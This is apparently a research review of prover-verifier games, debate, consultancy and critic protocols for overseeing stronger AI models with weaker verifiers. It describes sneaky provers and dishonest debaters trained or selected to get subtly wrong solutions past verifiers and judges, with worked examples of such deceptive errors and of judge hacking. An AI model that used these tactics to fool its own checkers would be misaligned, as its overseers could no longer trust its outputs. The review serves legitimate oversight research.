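OpenAI published sneaky solutions to the same problem from rounds 1 and 3, so differences in problem difficulty don't affect the comparison. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. The round 1 solution correctly finds that Shawna is 9 but then multiplies 5 by 9 to get 36, an error that a calculator would reveal. The round 3 solution calculates Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are right, but the solution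 mistranslates the question into numbers by using the father's multiple, five, in place of Aliya's age, three. A reader has to go back to the question to find this mistake.

Not every late solution was this careful. In another published example from late in round 3, the problem is to find how many trees Bart must cut down to burn five logs a day from November 1 to February 28, if each tree yields 75 logs. The right answer is 8 (120 days, 600 logs). The sneaky solution gives November 11 days, apparently because it is the eleventh month. It then subtracts 11 from 28 and gets 14, and divides 70 by 75 and gets 16.67. This is about as crude as the exam solution from round 0, but it still scored highly. GPT-4's ratings rose on average, but at least some obvious nonsense still got past a verifier of this size.

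### Later games with retrained critics

In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a similar game around single steps of a solution. A "sneaky generator" with 7 billion parameters rewrites a correct step as an incorrect one, and a critic of the same size decides whether the step is right. To check that the rewritten step is an error, another model tries to finish the problem several times from each version. The pair counts only if that model succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the rewritten one.

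They also matched generators and critics from different rounds against each other, which separates the attacker's progress from the critic's:

| Generator | Critic | Errors that the critic missed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 20.6% |
| After round 1 | Original | 32.5% |
| After round 1 | After round 1 | 13.2% |
| After round 2 | Original | 30.3% |

The generator clearly got better at fooling the original critic, though apparently all of that improvement came in the first round. It also produced genuine errors more often, in 33.6% of attempts after round 2 compared with 21.5% at the start. Together, these changes raised the share of attempts that both introduced a genuine error and fooled the original critic from about 4% to about 10%. But one round of retraining the critic more than cancelled this gain, leaving the generator less successful than it was at the start.

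Some of that fall may reflect the critic becoming stricter rather than more discerning. On PRM800K, a set of reasoning steps with human labels, the critic missed 25.8% of wrong steps before training and 13.9% after round 1, but the share of correct steps it rejected rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. After round 2 it missed 23.1% of wrong steps and rejected 25.2% of correct ones, both better than before training. The comparison loss that Kirchner and colleagues used has an advantage here, because a verifier can't reduce it just by scoring everything lower.

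More rounds did not always help. When Chen and colleagues trained the critic further on games between the round 1 generator and the round 1 critic, its accuracy on another benchmark fell from 76.8% to 72.0%. They suspected that the critic had little to learn from an opponent that lost 87% of the time. When they instead generated the second round's games by matching the same generator against the original, weaker critic, accuracy rose to 77.7%.

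Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, found that errors grew subtler over training. Their generator corrupts steps of worked solutions while a reward model learns to detect the corruption, and training switches between the two every five updates. On one problem about rolling a die, the generator at first miscounted the odd faces. Halfway through training, its steps looked consistent but misread the question, doubling every face when the rules called for doubling only some. Later it took a plain average of probabilities where the problem needed a weighted one. This resembles the change from wrong multiplication to wrong translation in the problem about Shawna's father. Here, however, the generator was not reset between rounds, so its growing skill may account for some of the progression.

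Juneja and colleagues also found that, even after training, their reward model repeatedly accepted solutions that applied a theorem where its conditions did not hold, such as a test for alternating series applied to a series that does not alternate. They suspect that the generator had trouble producing errors of this kind. If so, the reward model missed the same errors that the generator struggled to produce, and testing it against that generator would not have revealed the weakness.

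*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* reports the closest replication of the OpenAI experiment, using small open models: a 7-billion-parameter prover and a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. It changed several details to speed up training, including giving the sneaky prover the right answer. As in the OpenAI experiment, the helpful prover's accuracy declined after a certain number of steps. The run ended in round 4, when the sneaky prover failed to match the helpful prover's scores in eight passes through the data. This agrees with the original result, but the models were fairly weak. The trained prover solved only 22.3% of the test problems, while the same base model trained purely for correctness solved 57.0%.

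In that paper's own variant of the game, one problem is to find the total number of books a library lent over two days, given that it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. The answer is 168. In round 0, the sneaky prover reaches 168 halfway through, calls it the correct answer, adds 42 again to get 210, and ends by boasting about how convinced the verifier will be. In round 8, it correctly calculates 126 books for today and gives that as the total. The honest prover's round 8 solution goes through the same two steps and then gives 168 without showing the addition. The two round 8 solutions have the same content up to the last line, so a reader can tell them apart only by doing the missing addition.

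### Costlier deceptions, subtler flaws

Retraining the verifier probably explains both the slower attacks and the subtler flaws. A fresh prover will usually find the easiest trick that works. Retraining teaches the verifier to reject that trick, so the next prover has to train longer to find an error the verifier still accepts. The remaining errors are increasingly ones that a small model overlooks. The published samples are all successes that the verifier scored highly, so they don't show what a typical sneaky attempt looked like.

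Whether the sneaky prover became easier or harder to detect therefore depends on who is checking. When the verifier trained on the previous rounds' deceptions, new ones that fooled it became harder to produce and, in the game that Chen and colleagues ran, rarer. A reader who learns nothing between rounds faces better-made deceptions each time. In the invented example with ten portions, someone who checks two at random has an 87% chance of finding a flaw in the early solution, which has six bad portions, but only a 20% chance in the late one, which has one bad portion.

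## How rewards and verifier size changed the course

Deceiving the verifier became steadily harder with the SRC reward and verifiers of suitable size. Kirchner and colleagues also trained with two other rewards, and with verifiers ranging from a ten-thousandth of the prover's size to the same size. Some of these verifiers became no harder to fool over the rounds, and one became easier to fool before it improved.

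### A reward closer to the theory

CGC, which Kirchner and colleagues used as an attack on finished verifiers, can also serve as the reward in the main game. Both provers then train on

R = V if the solution fits the prover's role, and R = −2 otherwise,

where V is the verifier's score. In practice, any solution that fits the role earns more than any that does not, so CGC, unlike SRC, meets both conditions of Theorem 1.

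Retraining the verifier on earlier deceptions at first left it easier to fool. In each round, Kirchner and colleagues trained the provers until the sneaky one was almost always wrong and as convincing as the helpful prover, the same test they used in the separate attacks. The number of training steps this took fell from round 1 to round 3 and rose again only from round 5. This is consistent with Theorem 1, but someone who stopped at round 3 would have concluded that retraining makes the verifier worse.

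The difference between the rewards is easiest to see in the sneaky role. These are the same invented scores as in the earlier SRC example:

| Solution | Verifier's score | Sneaky reward under SRC | Sneaky reward under CGC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 3 | −2 | −2 |
| B, incorrect | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C, incorrect | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| D, correct | −1 | −1 | −2 |

A sneaky prover that switches from D to C gains nothing under SRC, because both are unconvincing, but gains two points under CGC. CGC therefore rewards the prover for being wrong from the start, even if it only becomes convincing later. Kirchner and colleagues saw this pattern in training, where the sneaky prover's accuracy fell faster under CGC than under SRC and its scores rose more slowly.

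Training can also go wrong when the rewards do too little to keep a player in its role. Chen and colleagues normally train their sneaky generator on two kinds of bad example: harmless changes to a step, and genuine errors that the critic catches. When they left out the harmless changes, only 12.1% of the generator's attempts produced a genuine error, compared with 21.5% before any adversarial training. Those errors fooled the original critic 19.6% of the time, about as often as the generator's errors had before adversarial training. A likely reason is that the steps that best fool a critic resemble correct ones, so a generator with no penalty for harmless changes drifts towards making them.

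### When the verifier learns style

Kirchner and colleagues think CGC did badly because the two provers diverged too early, each quickly finding its own way of earning reward and its own style. The verifier could then identify the prover by its style, the kind of giveaway that worried Anil and colleagues, without checking any mathematics.

Suppose 95% of the helpful prover's solutions are correct, 95% of the sneaky prover's are incorrect, and the verifier sees equal numbers of each. A verifier that only recognises each prover's style will be right 95% of the time. Training will then do very little to teach it arithmetic, and the next sneaky prover can fool it by writing a wrong solution in the helpful prover's style.

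The evidence comes from the very small model that Kirchner and colleagues trained to tell the sneaky and helpful roles apart, using a fresh copy for every 400 steps of prover training. They measured its success by the ROC AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that it gives a sneaky solution a higher "sneaky" score than a helpful one. If it scores two helpful solutions 0.2 and 0.6 and two sneaky ones 0.5 and 0.9, three of the four sneaky-helpful pairs are in the right order, so the ROC AUC is 0.75.

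With SRC, the figure had fallen to about chance by the last round, but with CGC the provers remained easy to tell apart throughout training. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that once a very small model can separate the provers completely, their solutions no longer help make the verifier more robust.

This explanation fits the results but isn't proven. The provers also separated in the first round with SRC, and the verifier still improved. Kirchner and colleagues didn't test whether the verifier would recover if they removed the stylistic differences from the CGC solutions. A weak verifier might itself cause separation, since it gives the sneaky prover little reason to imitate the helpful one. Kirchner and colleagues also mention that they may not have tuned CGC well and that it may need more rounds.

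### A prover rewarded only for convincing

Training a single prover without separate roles is one way to avoid separate styles. Kirchner and colleagues do this in what they call iterative goodharting, where the prover trains in every round on the goodharting reward, which is the verifier's score alone. This resembles ordinary RLHF, where a model trains against an imperfect reward model.

Each round continued until the prover's accuracy on its training problems averaged below 20% over the last 80 steps. The experimenters then sampled equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from checkpoints throughout the round and added them to the verifier's data for the next round.

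This prover was never told to be wrong, so if training it for high scores drives its accuracy below 20%, the verifier must be scoring some wrong solutions above the correct ones the prover would otherwise write. This drop in accuracy is usually called over-optimisation, but it is also a case of emergent judge hacking. It doesn't show that the prover internally represented its answers as false.

Over-optimisation generally came later in each successive round, whether the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, the same size, or in between. Verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size lost some of this progress between rounds. Up to a hundredth of the prover's size, larger verifiers needed fewer rounds before the prover could no longer over-optimise within 8,000 steps. Kirchner and colleagues call this perfect robustness, but it holds only for that reward and that many steps.

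Robustness to this prover carried over only partly to deliberate deceivers. Kirchner and colleagues took verifiers from goodharting runs, at a thousandth and three thousandths of the prover's size, and trained sneaky provers against them with SRC and CGC. These attackers needed more steps in some cases but not all. The larger verifiers did get better at picking a correct solution from a balanced set. A verifier that has learned to resist the errors a score-seeking prover happens to find may still be fooled by a prover rewarded for being wrong.

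### Verifiers that are too small or too large

In the role-based game with SRC, training went much the same way for verifiers between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's size. It went wrong when the verifier was smaller or larger than that.

| Verifier's size relative to the prover | Role-based training with SRC | Goodharting |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable, with weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow | Smaller gain in robustness |
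| 1/1,000 | Sneaky prover needed more steps over the rounds | Smaller gain, with some backsliding |
| 3/1,000 to 1/100 | Similar course to 1/1,000 | Largest gain |
| Equal | No gain in robustness, with accurate provers whose solutions were hard to follow | Smaller gain |

The smallest verifier rewarded some strange writing. One sample from round 0 answers the problem about Shawna's father, who is 45. It opens with many sentences about introducing "useful notations" and "useful concepts", multiplies 3 by 5 to get 190 dollars, adds 300 to get 385, and concludes that he paid 385 dollars. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a verifier can be too limited to check solutions at all. Scores from such a verifier do not train the helpful prover to be clear or the sneaky prover to be subtle.

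Kirchner and colleagues offer a different explanation for the largest verifier. They suggest that when the two models are very similar, the sneaky prover can more easily simulate the verifier's mistakes and so find errors the verifier will miss. If this is right, it's a problem for any plan to improve oversight simply by using a stronger verifier. But they did not test this explanation directly, and larger verifiers were harder to exploit than smaller ones over much of the range.

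They also can't rule out poor settings as the cause of both failures. The main setting they tuned was the share of the verifier's training data that came from each earlier round. They tuned these shares for SRC with a verifier a thousandth of the prover's size, based on whether robustness increased over the rounds, then reused them for other sizes and for CGC. A different mixture might have prevented the failures, which makes them less informative.

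The experimenters chose the successful run's settings partly for the result they reported, so that run is weaker evidence than the separate attacks by newly trained sneaky provers, which the verifiers had not trained against. The starting model seems to have mattered less. When Kirchner and colleagues repeated the game with models that had no extra training on mathematical text, it followed a similar course.

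### Letting the verifier ask questions

In all these versions, the prover submits a solution and the verifier scores it. Hammond and Adam-Day argue that this one-message format, which Anil and colleagues introduced, is a serious limitation. Anil and colleagues proved that equilibria correspond to valid proofs, but only for a verifier that never accepts a false claim. This restricts the game to problems in the complexity class NP, whose "yes" answers have short proofs that are easy to check, as a completed sudoku is. A verifier that can ask questions and tolerate a small chance of error can check answers to problems in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is probably much larger. Anil and colleagues pointed out that a prover's message could in principle contain a network that answers the verifier's questions, which would bring their game closer to a question-and-answer exchange.

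In Hammond and Adam-Day's counterexample to the original correspondence, one input is very common, so a verifier that minimises its average loss has an overriding incentive to get that input right, even if this means making errors elsewhere. For instance, a verifier that accepts every false claim of a type making up 3% of cases can still be 97% accurate. Their own protocol, neural interactive proofs ("nip"), lets the verifier question the prover and scores both on the worst case instead of the average. They prove that its approximate verifier-leading equilibria match valid proof systems.

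They tested several protocols on deciding whether a Python program meets its specification, a more realistic task than grade-school arithmetic. For each of 4,877 programming problems, they took one correct program and one with a small bug inserted by GPT-4o-mini. The typical bug changed only seven characters. GPT-4o acted as the prover and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. In nip, the prover tried to get every program accepted, so it was helpful when the program worked and deceptive when it did not. Because the prover had not written the bug, its deception was in its answers to the verifier's questions.

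Both models trained for eight rounds by expert iteration, which fine-tunes each model on the exchanges in which it earned a reward. The models restarted from their original weights each round, as in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment. Nip and a version that lets the verifier question two provers separately improved accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. The two-prover version also had the fewest programs that the verifier misjudged in all ten attempts.

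In the debate protocol, and for the verifier trained alone, verifiers already rejected too many programs, and expert iteration made this worse because it kept only the exchanges in which the verdict was correct. Suppose a verifier accepts 40 of 100 working programs and rejects 90 of 100 buggy ones. Its next training set will contain 40 acceptances and 90 rejections, so acceptances make up only 31% of the verdicts even though half the programs work. The set will leave out the 60 working programs that the verifier wrongly rejected, which are the ones it most needs to learn from.

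Hammond and Adam-Day reduced the drift by replacing the verifier's verdict with the true one in a share of exchanges that fell from 80% to zero over training. This had mixed effects on the accuracy of the interactive protocols, but it lowered the share of programs that were always misjudged in every one of them, especially debate. They suggest that debate had leaned so heavily towards rejection because a debater attacking a program needs to identify only one bad line, while its opponent has to defend every line. On tasks like this, a dishonest critic may have an easier job than a dishonest defender.

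The experiment provides less evidence about how the deceptive player changed. Both models were training, so the rise in verifier accuracy does not show whether the prover became better or worse at deceiving. Hammond and Adam-Day also had GPT-4o-mini check transcripts from each round for whether provers kept to their assigned side and quoted accurately, but these checks did not measure the provers' success. In one published debate transcript from after training, the debater apparently assigned to defend a program volunteers a possible flaw in it, so eight rounds had evidently not trained it to defend its side consistently.

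A more recent test, in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), used a deceiver with no adversarial training. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 argued for wrong answers to graduate-level science questions, and the verifier, a smaller model called Haiku 4.5, accepted them in 12 of 198 attempts (6.1%). When the instructions added that the verifier was a smaller model and that the defence should stay convincing, Haiku accepted them in 18 of 198 (9.1%), a difference small enough to be chance. These rates cover only two prompts and don't show how often a prover would succeed after thousands of training steps spent searching for the verifier's weaknesses, a limitation stated in the paper.

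### The legibility tax and the decoupled game

Even when the game went well, Kirchner and colleagues' helpful prover never became as accurate as a model trained only to get the right answer. Its accuracy rose over the rounds but reached only about 60%, compared with about 80% for the other model, according to Kim and Lee in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. This loss of accuracy in exchange for checkable solutions is called the legibility tax. It matters because a developer might choose to deploy the more accurate, less checkable model.

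Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, found a hint of a similar trade-off in models not trained to be legible. They gave two small models increasingly long portions of a larger model's reasoning and measured how often the small models reached the right answer. Across 12 reasoning models, the more accurate ones tended to write reasoning that helped the small models less, though the correlation was weak (−0.39). The most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, came eleventh for usefulness, but Kimi-K2-Thinking was third for accuracy and first for usefulness, so the trade-off may be avoidable.

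Kirchner and colleagues thought their estimate of it might be too pessimistic, because the prover had to work out the answer and justify it to the verifier in the same text. They suggested training one model to find answers and another to turn the first model's reasoning into something checkable.

Kim and Lee built a similar game, in which they first trained a solver only for correctness and then froze it. A "faithful translator" rewrites the solver's reasoning in checkable form and must keep the solver's answer. A "sneaky translator" receives the same reasoning and the true answer, and must argue for an answer other than the true one. The verifier scores both translations.

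When the solver is wrong, the faithful translator has to present a false answer. In the theoretical version of the game, it is rewarded for convincing the verifier of that answer, which makes it a second deceiver. In the experiments, Kim and Lee reversed the sign of the reward when the solver was wrong, so a faithful translation that scores 1.5 standardised units above average earns −1.5 instead of 1.5. The faithful translator therefore learns to keep a wrong answer without making it persuasive.

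Kim and Lee ran eight rounds, resetting the translators and verifier each time, but they report the course of training only for the first two. The sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing falsehoods in round 2 than in round 1. This agrees with the SRC result, but a single increase is weak evidence of a trend. The verifier's training data gave each round twice the weight of the one before. By round 3, just over half the weight fell on the latest translators, so the verifier might have been better prepared for recent tricks than for old ones. A preliminary run with a verifier a third of the size brought little visible improvement in legibility, which fits the idea that a verifier can be too weak for a prover to learn anything from it.

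The tax on accuracy almost disappeared. The faithful translator answered 56.9% of test problems correctly, compared with the solver's 57.0%. But the translator was unlikely to lose much accuracy, since it was given the solver's answer and told to end with it. Kim and Lee also note that the prover in their version of the ordinary game may have scored so much lower partly because it had no room to reason before writing its solution.

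It remains uncertain whether the translations became easier to check. Kim and Lee observed that the translations grew shorter and more structured, but did not test them on people. In their library example, the faithful translation from round 0 shows the addition in full, while the round 8 version leaves it out.

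## Debaters strengthened by best-of-n selection

The sneaky provers described so far became more convincing over thousands of training steps. Best-of-n selection strengthens a debater without further training by generating n arguments and keeping the most convincing one. At n = 1 the debater is the ordinary model, and experimenters can raise n gradually to see how a stronger debater affects the judge.

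### How selection changes the odds

Suppose an experimenter has a pool of N scored arguments, ranked from 1 (least convincing) to N (most convincing). Drawing n of them at random, with replacement, and keeping the best one selects the argument of rank r with probability

(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n.

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above r. The second is the chance that every draw ranks below r, so the difference is the chance that the best draw has rank r. In a pool of 50, the top argument has a 2% chance of selection at n = 1, 18% at n = 10 and 33% at n = 20. One scored pool is therefore enough to calculate the effect of many values of n.

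More selection can reverse an advantage for honesty. As an invented example, suppose a judge's scores for honest arguments fall evenly between 0.4 and 0.8, and its scores for dishonest ones fall evenly between 0 and 1. The expected best of n scores spread evenly between a and b is a + (b − a) × n/(n + 1). If both sides use the same n and the judge picks the higher-scoring argument, the results are:

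| n | Expected best honest score | Expected best dishonest score | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 45% |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 28% |
| 16 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 2% |

In this example, dishonest arguments score lower on average than honest ones, but their scores vary more, and best-of-n selection keeps only the highest-scoring argument. Honesty would therefore appear to win in a test at n = 1 but lose at n = 16. The example leaves out the opponent's replies, which might lower the score of a dishonest argument that looks convincing on its own. Experiments are needed to determine whether they do.

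### Debates about a hidden story

Khan and colleagues ran the first systematic test. They took questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, choosing ones that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly but most readers with 45 seconds had got wrong. The dishonest debater defended the most tempting wrong answer. Each side had three turns and could quote the story to the judge, who could not otherwise see it. A program marked each quotation as genuine or unverified.

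In most of the tests, GPT-4-Turbo both judged the debates and scored the candidate arguments. The debaters wrote their turns at the same time, so the scoring model rated each candidate next to a placeholder in which the opponent only insisted on being right. Selection therefore favoured arguments that looked good against a reply with no substance.

The experimenters compared 20 debaters built from GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo and two versions of Claude. Some used best-of-n, with n up to 32, and some revised their drafts in response to a critic. A tournament gave each debater an Elo rating. Opponents debated every question twice, swapping sides, so the overall rating measured persuasiveness regardless of who was right. The experimenters then measured the judge's accuracy by having each debater argue against a copy of itself on a separate set of 400 questions.

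Judge accuracy rose with the debaters' Elo ratings. More persuasive debaters were better at arguing both sides, but their advantage was larger when they defended the correct answer. With GPT-4-Turbo debaters at best-of-16, the judge was right 76% of the time, compared with 48% when it had only the question and 92.5% when it could read the story.

In consultancy, by contrast, consultants arguing for wrong answers gained more than those arguing for right ones as n increased, and judge accuracy fell, to 54% at best-of-16. Khan and colleagues suggest that ordinary training had already made the models good at defending correct answers and poor at defending incorrect ones, so selection had more room to improve the dishonest side.

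Their debate data also resemble the invented example in that the scores of the dishonest debater's candidates varied much more than those of the honest debater's, which gave selection more weak arguments to discard. Yet the honest debater kept its advantage. The judge was about as accurate after one or two turns as after three, and a one-turn debate has no replies, so the honest debater's exposure of lies probably does not explain this advantage.

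Verified quotations probably mattered more than the debaters' arguments. The judge's accuracy fell when Khan and colleagues removed the quotations, and rose when they removed the arguments instead. The judge benefited from seeing genuine evidence from both sides, but the debaters' own words helped the dishonest side. Stronger debaters also used more genuine quotations, so some of the benefit attributed to persuasiveness may have come from better evidence.

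### How far the trend can be trusted

The rise in accuracy across the 20 debaters cannot be attributed to selection alone, because the underlying model had the largest influence on a debater's rating. Claude 2.1 at best-of-4 rated 79 points above the same model without selection, which corresponds to winning about 61% of debates between them. GPT-3.5-Turbo at best-of-16 rated 60 points below Claude 2.1 without selection. Better models may find better quotations for reasons unrelated to pressure to win. However, the opposite trends for debate and consultancy remained when Khan and colleagues looked only at best-of-n versions of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo.

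The trend is least clear among the strongest debaters, where it would matter most for overseeing future models. Arnesen and colleagues call the relationship between skill and accuracy ambiguous for debaters at the level of GPT-4. GPT-4-Turbo's persuasiveness stopped rising beyond best-of-16, but the best-of-32 version also sampled its arguments with more randomness, so the plateau may reflect that randomness rather than a limit on what selection can achieve.

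When an earlier version of GPT-4 without chat training selected the arguments, GPT-4-Turbo judged the resulting debates less accurately, and the link between debater skill and accuracy weakened. But when GPT-4-Turbo selected the arguments, accuracy tended to rise with debater skill for three different judges, so the main result did not depend on a single judge's preferences.

The fall in judge accuracy under consultancy may also depend partly on the choice of judge. Arnesen and colleagues point out that the GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time, although half of them were defending wrong answers. A judge that agrees with 90% of such consultants can be right at most 60% of the time, even if it disagrees only with consultants who are wrong. In Arnesen and colleagues' own experiments, the same model agreed with consultants 72% of the time before any consultancy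 training. Selection probably made the judge's errors worse, but accuracy might have fallen more slowly with a less agreeable judge.

### Tasks with no hidden text

A judge that can't read the story has to rely on the debaters. In many tasks that debate is meant for, the judge could see the same information as the debaters but would be worse at reasoning about it. Before its study in which Alice and Bob debated mathematics solutions, Google DeepMind covered both situations in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024). Three of that paper's nine tasks hid an article from the judge. Five gave everyone the same text and covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, and the ninth included images.

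The main debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5 using best-of-4 selection, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. The experimenters had the debater model choose the most persuasive of its four arguments instead of using the judge's scores. This selected less directly for arguments that exploited the judge's particular weaknesses than Khan and colleagues' method did.

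Best-of-4 selection raised the debaters' Elo rating but did not significantly change judge accuracy. Kenton and colleagues call this a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method, since best-of-n was meant as a substitute for training. The sign is only mild because four samples chosen by someone other than the judge apply little selection pressure, and because the dishonest side did not gain a clear advantage.

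The earlier trend was weaker when debaters of different strengths were compared. On tasks with a hidden article, judges were somewhat more accurate when the debaters were stronger. On text tasks without a hidden article, the debaters differed less in persuasiveness and the judge's accuracy changed little. The correct answer was still easier to argue for, but this advantage did not clearly grow with the debaters' strength.

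The judge's mistakes suggest one reason. The experimenters read 12 logic debates that their strongest judge had decided wrongly, and traced 11 of the errors to the judge's faulty logic. The honest debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument. More skilful debaters would not necessarily have prevented these errors, because the judge already had the information it needed.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) compares models of different general capability, without using selection to create the differences. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods, debater performance stayed constant as capability rose, while judge performance improved. The experiment assumed that both debaters would argue their sides faithfully.

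That assumption often fails when the wrong answer is hard to defend. Khan and colleagues tested debate without hidden text on ten benchmarks, using equally capable debaters and judges. Debate did worse than simpler ways of asking a model on every benchmark except TruthfulQA. Debaters assigned a wrong answer often conceded or admitted the errors in their own arguments. If the dishonest debater always concedes, judge accuracy is 100%, but the test doesn't measure how well the judge resists deception.

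Kenton and colleagues also sorted their existing debates to examine what happens when a model defends the answer it would have chosen itself. The model chose correctly on 88% of the hidden-article questions and 84% of the other text questions. In consultancy, the judge was about as likely to accept its wrong choices as its right ones. In debate, where the model faced an opponent, the judge rejected far more of the wrong choices but also more of the right ones. There was still little sign that stronger debaters made the judge more accurate on these tasks.

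### Selecting solutions, critiques and rebuttals

Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment measured how often the selected answers were correct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played a proposer, who writes a solution, and a critic, who attacks it. In the longest version, the proposer also replies to the critic. Under the prompts, the critic may not admit that a solution is right, so it is a dishonest debater when the solution is correct. The proposer may not admit that its solution is wrong, which makes its rebuttal dishonest when the solution is incorrect.

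The judge, a smaller open model called Qwen3.6-35B, outputs "yes" or "no" to indicate whether the solution is correct. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". For each question, the experimenters generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This came to about 52,500 outputs and cost around $500.

They then worked backwards through the debate:

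1. For each critique, they favoured the rebuttals that gave the solution the highest scores.
2. For each solution, they favoured the critiques that left it with the lowest scores after rebuttal.
3. Among the solutions, they favoured those with the highest remaining scores.

The rank formula supplies the probabilities at every step, with the order reversed for the critic, and each player has its own n. A table of invented scores, without rebuttals, shows how a critic can change the choice:

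| Solution | No critique | After two possible critiques | Average after critique | After the stronger critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, incorrect | 0.9 | 0.8 or 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.3 |
| B, correct | 0.7 | 0.7 or 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.6 |

Selection against the judge alone picks A, but selection with an ordinary critic, represented by the average, picks B. Using the stronger critique widens the gap, and B is still selected.

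The 28 questions were competitive programming problems, visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and mathematical theorems to prove in the proof-checking language Lean. Sonnet 4.6 had solved each question in more than 5% but no more than 60% of attempts, which left room for improvement.

Selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the share of selected solutions that were correct by about 20 percentage points on ARC. On the programming questions, that share fell as n went from 1 to 20, even though the judge accepted more of the solutions. Selection had picked out wrong programs that the judge scored above the right ones, a problem known as judge hacking.

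Adding a critic reversed much of the damage. On the programming and Lean questions, it lowered the proposer's win rate and raised the accuracy of the selected solutions. Letting the proposer reply raised accuracy further on programming and ARC. But on Lean, the reply lowered accuracy and raised the proposer's win rate, which suggests that it helped incorrect proofs more than correct ones.

When Arcadia Alignment let the proposer think for as many words as the full debate used, debate still did better on programming and ARC, so the extra text was not the whole explanation. On Lean, the extra thinking helped more than debate did. The experiments with other debaters and judges, and with 30 randomly chosen questions, gave broadly similar results.

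### Why a stronger critic seemed to make no difference

Having a critic mattered, but the critic's strength did not seem to. Raising the critic from best-of-1 to best-of-10 did not detectably change the accuracy of the selected solutions overall, and strengthening the rebuttals made no clear difference either. Taken at face value, this would mean that a developer could train the proposer against a fixed critic and skip self-play.

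The test doesn't justify that conclusion, because it had only 28 questions and its confidence intervals were too wide to tell a small benefit from none. Selection also makes the estimates noisier. By the rank formula, a best-of-10 critic with a pool of 50 puts 65% of its weight on five critiques, so a few unusual ones can change the result.

The critic may also have had too little room to improve the results. If 30% of solutions are correct, a proposer choosing between two independent attempts has no correct option 49% of the time, and even a perfect critic can't help in those cases. On some tasks, accuracy was already close to its ceiling. A stronger critic might matter only once the proposer has learned to beat the ordinary one, and it's not clear that the proposer learned to do so in this experiment.

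The comparison at best-of-1 was also unusually favourable to the ordinary critic, because its score for each solution was already an average over all 50 critiques. A follow-up comment beneath Arcadia Alignment's report separates the effect of averaging critiques from that of choosing the most damaging one, using the same number of samples for each. Averaging had a large effect, while choosing the most damaging critique added little, except on programming questions with a rebuttal. The null result therefore does not show that one ordinary critique per solution would be enough.

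A stronger critic improved accuracy on five of the ten programming questions, apparently because it was better at calculating an input on which the program fails. Strengthening the critic reduced accuracy on another question, where even the selected critic could not find such an input.

In one of the published successes, the critic correctly rejected a formula but made a calculation error of its own. The problem asks how many steps a random walk needs on average to visit every point of a tree. For a tree with one central point and two end points, the proposed formula gives 6. In a weak critique, the critic accepted that value and found no error, and the solution scored 0.59. In a stronger critique, the critic claimed the correct value was 4, and the solution's score fell to 0. The true value is 5, because reaching the first end takes one step and reaching the other then takes four on average.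 The judge rewarded a confident counterexample without properly checking it, and a dishonest critic could use the same tactic against a correct formula.

The critic could not reason in private, so it sometimes raised false objections before reaching a real one. Arcadia Alignment notes that this may have made the judge distrust it. Letting the judge reason before its verdict changed little on the programming questions, but nobody tested a critic that could reason in private first. So far, the evidence supports adding a critic on some tasks but doesn't show whether the critic has to keep improving.

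### Images, frozen judges and retrained judges

A 2026 version of the image experiment by Irving and colleagues also raises doubts about how much a strong opponent adds. The judge must identify an image after seeing four of its 36 cells. In consultancy, one agent names a class, such as the digit 7, and shows four cells that support it. In debate, an opponent chooses two of the four cells and tries to lower the judge's confidence in the named class.

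The experimenters varied the pressure with quantilisers, which rank the choices and pick one at random from those near the top. Pressure ranges from none, when the quantiliser picks from all the choices, to full, when it always picks the top one. A quantiliser that picks from the top tenth is at most ten times as likely to make any given choice as random selection is. With the frozen judge, the agents calculated the outcome of every possible play, so they could not overlook a useful trick as a language model might.

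This judge had been trained on randomly chosen cells. The table gives the percentage of images for which the first agent named the true class. "Whitened" images have been processed to remove simple statistical differences between classes.

| Images | No pressure | Consultancy at full pressure | Four-turn debate at full pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 93.5 | 90.4 | 95.3 |
| Handwritten digits, whitened | 94.7 | 72.0 | 93.3 |
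| Clothing | 79.4 | 72.6 | 79.6 |
| Clothing, whitened | 72.5 | 50.6 | 73.6 |
| Small colour photographs | 49.1 | 40.9 | 47.8 |
| Small colour photographs, whitened | 44.4 | 31.5 | 40.3 |

More pressure made consultants less truthful on all six sets of images, while debate prevented most of the decline. But even at its best setting, debate beat applying no pressure by only 2.9 points at most. With no pressure, the agent names the class that the judge favours on average across all possible sets of four cells. Averaging protects against a few misleading sets, and the opponent seems to have protected against them too, by making them harder to reach. As with the language-model critics, much of the benefit may have come from steadier scores, and little from a contest between increasingly skilful players.

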